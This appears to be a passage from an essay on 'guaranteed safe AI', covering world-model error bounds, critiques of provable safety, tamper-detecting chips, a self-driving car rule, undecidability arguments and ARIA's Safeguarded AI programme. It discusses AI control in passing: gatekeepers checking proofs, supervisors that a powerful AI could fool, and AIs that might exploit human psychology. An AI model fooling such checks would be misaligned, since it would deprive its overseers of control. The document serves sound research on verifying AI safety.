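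They want a world model because tests reveal little about rare failures or changed conditions. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This estimate is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. The result would also stop applying if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive.

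### How model error limits the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answered that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable.

A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most e if the world model is adequate, and suppose the model is inadequate with probability d. In the worst case, an inadequate model always leads to harm. Then

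probability of harm ≤ (1 − d)·e + d ≤ e + d

If e is one in a million and d is one in a hundred, the limit is 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. Reducing e to one in a billion through better proofs would leave the limit at about one in a hundred, but halving d through better measurements would cut it almost in half.

The risk may be much lower, since an inadequate model does not always cause harm. If only one inadequate model in ten does, the total risk is about one in a thousand. But the one-in-ten figure is an estimate about situations where the model is wrong, and no proof supports it.

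Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the proved property should hold for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and one step a second, this lower bound falls to 37 percent in less than 12 days. They suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small.

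Sometimes people have no good basis for assigning a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues would then have the model list everything a person might do, and require the verifier to prove safety in each case. The person taking a bath, for instance, might open the hot tap at any moment. This avoids guessing how likely each action is, but the proof does not cover any action missing from the list.

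### Missing models of bodies and societies

Nora Ammann co-wrote the 2024 proposal. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques she knew of.

Dickson starts with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that certain internal errors would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk. If proofs had prevented all those software failures and nothing else had gone wrong on those missions, the failure rate would have been about 40 percent.

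He thinks the threats that worry people most are much harder to model than a landing. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which is far simpler than a human cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Disinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developers cannot know whether a reader will ignore its answer, post it online or put it in a political speech, and even a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context.

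A perfect model would also need data about the present state of the world. Dickson mentioned a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, a rate at which a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. They proposed inferring such facts from observations and allowing for uncertainty. Dickson objected that collecting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of the work.

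He doubted that AI would solve these problems in time. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, but he had already accepted that this was likely. A proof checker can reject a wrong proof within seconds, whereas testing a model of a disease may take years of experiments.

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws governing everyday life, and that engineers have dependable simplified models for chips, fluids and structures. His more important point was that people can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so they don't need to verify whatever systems they already have.

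The water heater shows how much this can achieve. Suppose the tank loses 20 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the room, and the engineers fit a heating element of only 1,300 watts. The water stops warming when the losses equal the heating, which happens at

1,300 / 20 = 65 degrees above room temperature

If the room is never warmer than 25 °C, the water never exceeds 90 °C, even if the sensor sticks or the program crashes. The drawback of this simpler proof is that the water heats up slowly. But if the owner wraps the tank in a jacket that halves the heat loss to save energy, the element can heat the water by up to 130 degrees, which is enough to boil it.

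Omohundro's reply is therefore strong for machines but much weaker for human bodies and societies, which engineers cannot redesign to make a proof easier. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help much there either. Nobody can calculate from the behaviour of particles how a virus will affect a patient, so biologists have to find out by experiment.

### Three promises about a DNA synthesizer

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing tool Hypothesis, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he liked formal verification but thought several papers had claimed too much for it. Even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and a proof that treats them as exact real numbers ignores rounding. Omohundro agreed that verifying large language models directly is probably impractical. He instead wants a "gatekeeper"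 that checks proofs about the actions a model proposes.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected to this approach, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. His example was the DNA synthesizer in the terrorist story. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". He took this to mean proving that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, which he said would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does.

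Omohundro replied that they had never proposed this. Instead, he said, a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is far more practical, but Hatfield-Dodds was not entirely to blame for the misunderstanding, because the 2023 paper also says that AI design software would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues include both an easy and a hard version in the same paper: a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

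| Promise | What the machine checks | What people still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| It makes only approved sequences. | Whether the order is on the list | Whether approved sequences are safe, including when somebody joins them together |
| It never makes certain known pathogens. | Whether the order matches or resembles one of them | Which altered versions are still dangerous |
| It makes nothing harmful. | What the sequence could do in a body or an ecosystem | Far more biology than anyone knows |

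DNA is written in four letters, so a pathogen with 5,000 letters has 15,000 versions that differ from it by one letter. A machine that rejects only exact matches would print all of them. A machine that prints only sequences on an approved list would reject them, but it would also reject every new vaccine until the board approved it. In either case, the theorem covers only what the machine prints, and the rest of the argument for safety depends on the board's judgement.

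Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the idea of using AI only to build verified tools. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, so people would keep using it. A user can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answers to a robot. Omohundro acknowledges this danger and wants to control the hardware that such agents need, but he worries that even tiny models running on phones may be powerful enough to cause harm.

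Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that a world model only moves the problem. They wrote that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Writing them down is useful because a regulator can challenge a written premise. But Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend their time asking directly what could go wrong, which also makes beliefs explicit. Neither side has settled the practical question of which method finds more mistakes for the same effort.

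Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. It would not show that the models a verifier needs are possible, because the AI has to predict only one plan well enough for it to work, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The AI's model can also be unreadable.

### Matching a proof to a machine

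Dickson asked how a buyer could know that even a perfect proof about a synthesizer describes the actual machine. The circuits may differ from the drawings, or somebody may have added a back door. Inspectors might have to take the machine apart, and giving them that much access creates security risks. A chatbot's user is in a worse position because the computer that runs it may be on another continent.

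This conflicts with Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that people can check proofs with very little trust in one another. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries accepted partly because they could verify compliance. Those countries relied heavily on inspectors and satellites, so the comparison supports Dickson's view that people would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering. A chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign its messages. Sensors would detect changes in temperature, pressure or electric fields, and the chip would erase the key if somebody tried to open it. A valid signature would be evidence, even to someone far away, that nobody had opened the chip.

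That would reduce the number of inspections, but someone would still have to confirm that the factory built the right chip and that the sensors work. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of tamper detection among the problems still to solve. They also note that an attacker could set off the alarm to disable the hardware.

### A car that does not cause crashes

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim defends provable safety by trying to show only that the method can work for a car in traffic. He accepts that every proof about a physical system is conditional on a model, and that no proof can show that Newtonian physics is correct.

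One proposal for a self-driving car would start with a verified operating-system kernel, such as seL4. Ordinary engineering tests would establish how often the sensors fail. A neural network could drive the car, but a simple verified program would block any command that broke the rules of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a formal account of how a car must drive to avoid causing accidents.

A rule for following another car shows what such a proof needs. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second. The car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8, it needs at least 25. The car behind must therefore keep a gap of

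60 − 25 = 35 metres

If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, the premise about its brakes is false. The car behind then has only 35 metres to stop, and it hits the front car at about 14 metres a second even though it obeyed the rule.

Manheim accepts such cases because he requires only that the car not *cause* accidents. People judge human drivers the same way, and a stronger requirement would be impossible to meet, since anyone could drive into the car. But this requirement offers less to a passenger, who also wants to avoid crashes that other people cause.

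After publishing his list of conditions, he added, in edits marked in the text, that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid them and that no meteor or lightning hits the car. McCarthy had the same problem with his rowing boat example, where there was always another condition to add, such as the absence of a sea monster.

The verified program also depends on the neural network's perception. If the network misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow, the program may allow the car to drive on. Manheim includes such errors in the failure rate, so the quality of the guarantee depends on tests of the network. He argues that people should blame anyone who deliberately hides a stop sign, as they would if a human had been driving. This is a reasonable rule about responsibility, but engineers still need to know how often people hide signs to predict the number of crashes.

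### What the two sides mean by "guarantee"

Some of the dispute is about what "guaranteed" means. Dickson thought that most advocates were promising a failure rate of zero for AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a safety specification may include probabilities, and that the 2024 proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero. He is right about that paper, which accepts a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson's description fits the 2023 paper better, since Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only "guaranteed solution" to the problem of controlling AI.

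A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* welcomed the plan to monitor AI systems during operation, but wrote that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee. When a guarantee depends on a world model, monitoring can warn people that the model no longer fits the world. Manheim and Dickson reach different conclusions, but both accept that proofs about cars are conditional on approximate models, and Dickson expects such proofs to save lives.

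Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word in the same way. The same commenter called it "risible" to claim that people can build useful *sound over-approximations* of the world, which are models that allow everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model might assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres a second. That may be enough to prove something about a robot, but the proof applies only if nobody runs.

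It is hard to think of an equivalent for a person reading a chatbot's answers. If the model allows the reader to do anything, the reader could do harm after any answer, so the verifier has to reject every answer. If the model excludes some reactions, somebody needs evidence that people never have them. Ammann wrote in her response that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a critic there asked her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The critic suspected that the proposal would in practice restrict such AIs to tasks with formally checkable answers, and asked how much valuable work that would cover.

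Whether these proposals succeed depends on how accurately people can model each other and other living things, how soon AI will help with that, and whether anyone can build hardware that reliably detects tampering. The answers will probably differ from one use to another, so supporters could be right about encryption software but wrong about persuasive chatbots.

### Do undecidability theorems rule this out?

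Two recent papers argue from mathematical logic that verifiably safe AGI is impossible. Both use versions of Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He then considers only finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that nobody can certify an AGI's safety across all possible finite hardware.

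These theorems are about deciding *every* case. As Maurer pointed out in 1979, such results do not prevent anyone from proving one chosen program correct. Hoare proved his division program correct even though it has infinitely many possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite machine, although the search may take impossibly long.

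He also argues that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying program whether it will remain safe after its next modification. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

A small example shows that this is too strong. Suppose the water heater's controller rewrites itself every midnight to display a higher day number, and copies the cut-off code unchanged. Its behaviour keeps changing, but if the first version commands the heater off at 80, then by induction every later version does too. Another of his conditions is that the rule for self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that accepts only changes with valid proofs of safety doesn't meet that condition, as long as its axioms are true.

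He also considers having one AGI supervise another, and argues that each supervisor would need a supervisor in turn, because anything weaker could be fooled. This argument may hold for a supervisor that has to judge safety unaided, but a proof checker only has to check a proof that the AGI has already found.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under strict definitions of those terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It is an *AGI* only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

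In the simplest version, people ask a system A whether various programs always stop. One of them is this program, G:

```
if A answers "G always stops":  loop forever
otherwise:                      stop
```

If A answered that G always stops, G would loop forever and A's answer would be false. Because A is safe, it never gives that answer, and so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never state its conclusion. A therefore fails to solve a problem that a human can solve, so by definition it is not an AGI.

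The proof is correct, but its consequences for safety are small. A system that declined to answer questions about G could still cure diseases or run a power station. A human expert would also be unable to answer if her name replaced A in the program, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that human reasoning is superior to every AI. Their definition of "safety" concerns whether answers are true, so it doesn't rule out a system that truthfully announces a harmful act and then performs it. Their argument itself includes a short proof that one chosen program, G, stops.

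Undecidability theorems matter to a designer who wants a gate that always reaches a decision and never accepts an unsafe program, because such a gate must sometimes reject a safe program for which it has found no proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods with this limitation. The theorems give no estimate of how often a gate will reject useful programs, which depends on the programs people submit.

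### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. ARIA originally wanted to use scientific world models and proofs to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

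The programme had three parts, and by May 2026 all of them had changed.

| Part | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs | Expanded; the tools are to become open infrastructure |
| Machine learning | Frontier AI to help experts model complicated real systems, and training for verifiable autonomous systems | Dropped in the form originally planned |
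| Applications | An autonomous AI system with quantitative safety guarantees in real use | Mainly cybersecurity |

The change began in late 2025, when ARIA moved money and effort from machine learning to the tools. Its later announcement, *Safeguarded AI*, added the shift towards cybersecurity. ARIA says the core mission, to build a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI, is unchanged. It named microelectronics as another likely early use of the toolkit. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director and wrote a second version of the programme's thesis.

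ARIA's stated goal is now to give AI-produced code, control systems and models quantitative guarantees of correctness and safe failure. It still lists electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible demonstrations, alongside secure software and hardware, but in May 2026 it described all of them as future work.

The programme has moved towards problems that need less of a world model. One example in the 2024 proposal is an AI that translates old C programs into the safer language Rust. Its world model has to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The world model for another example, an AI that stabilizes the climate, would have to predict how the climate responds to each intervention.
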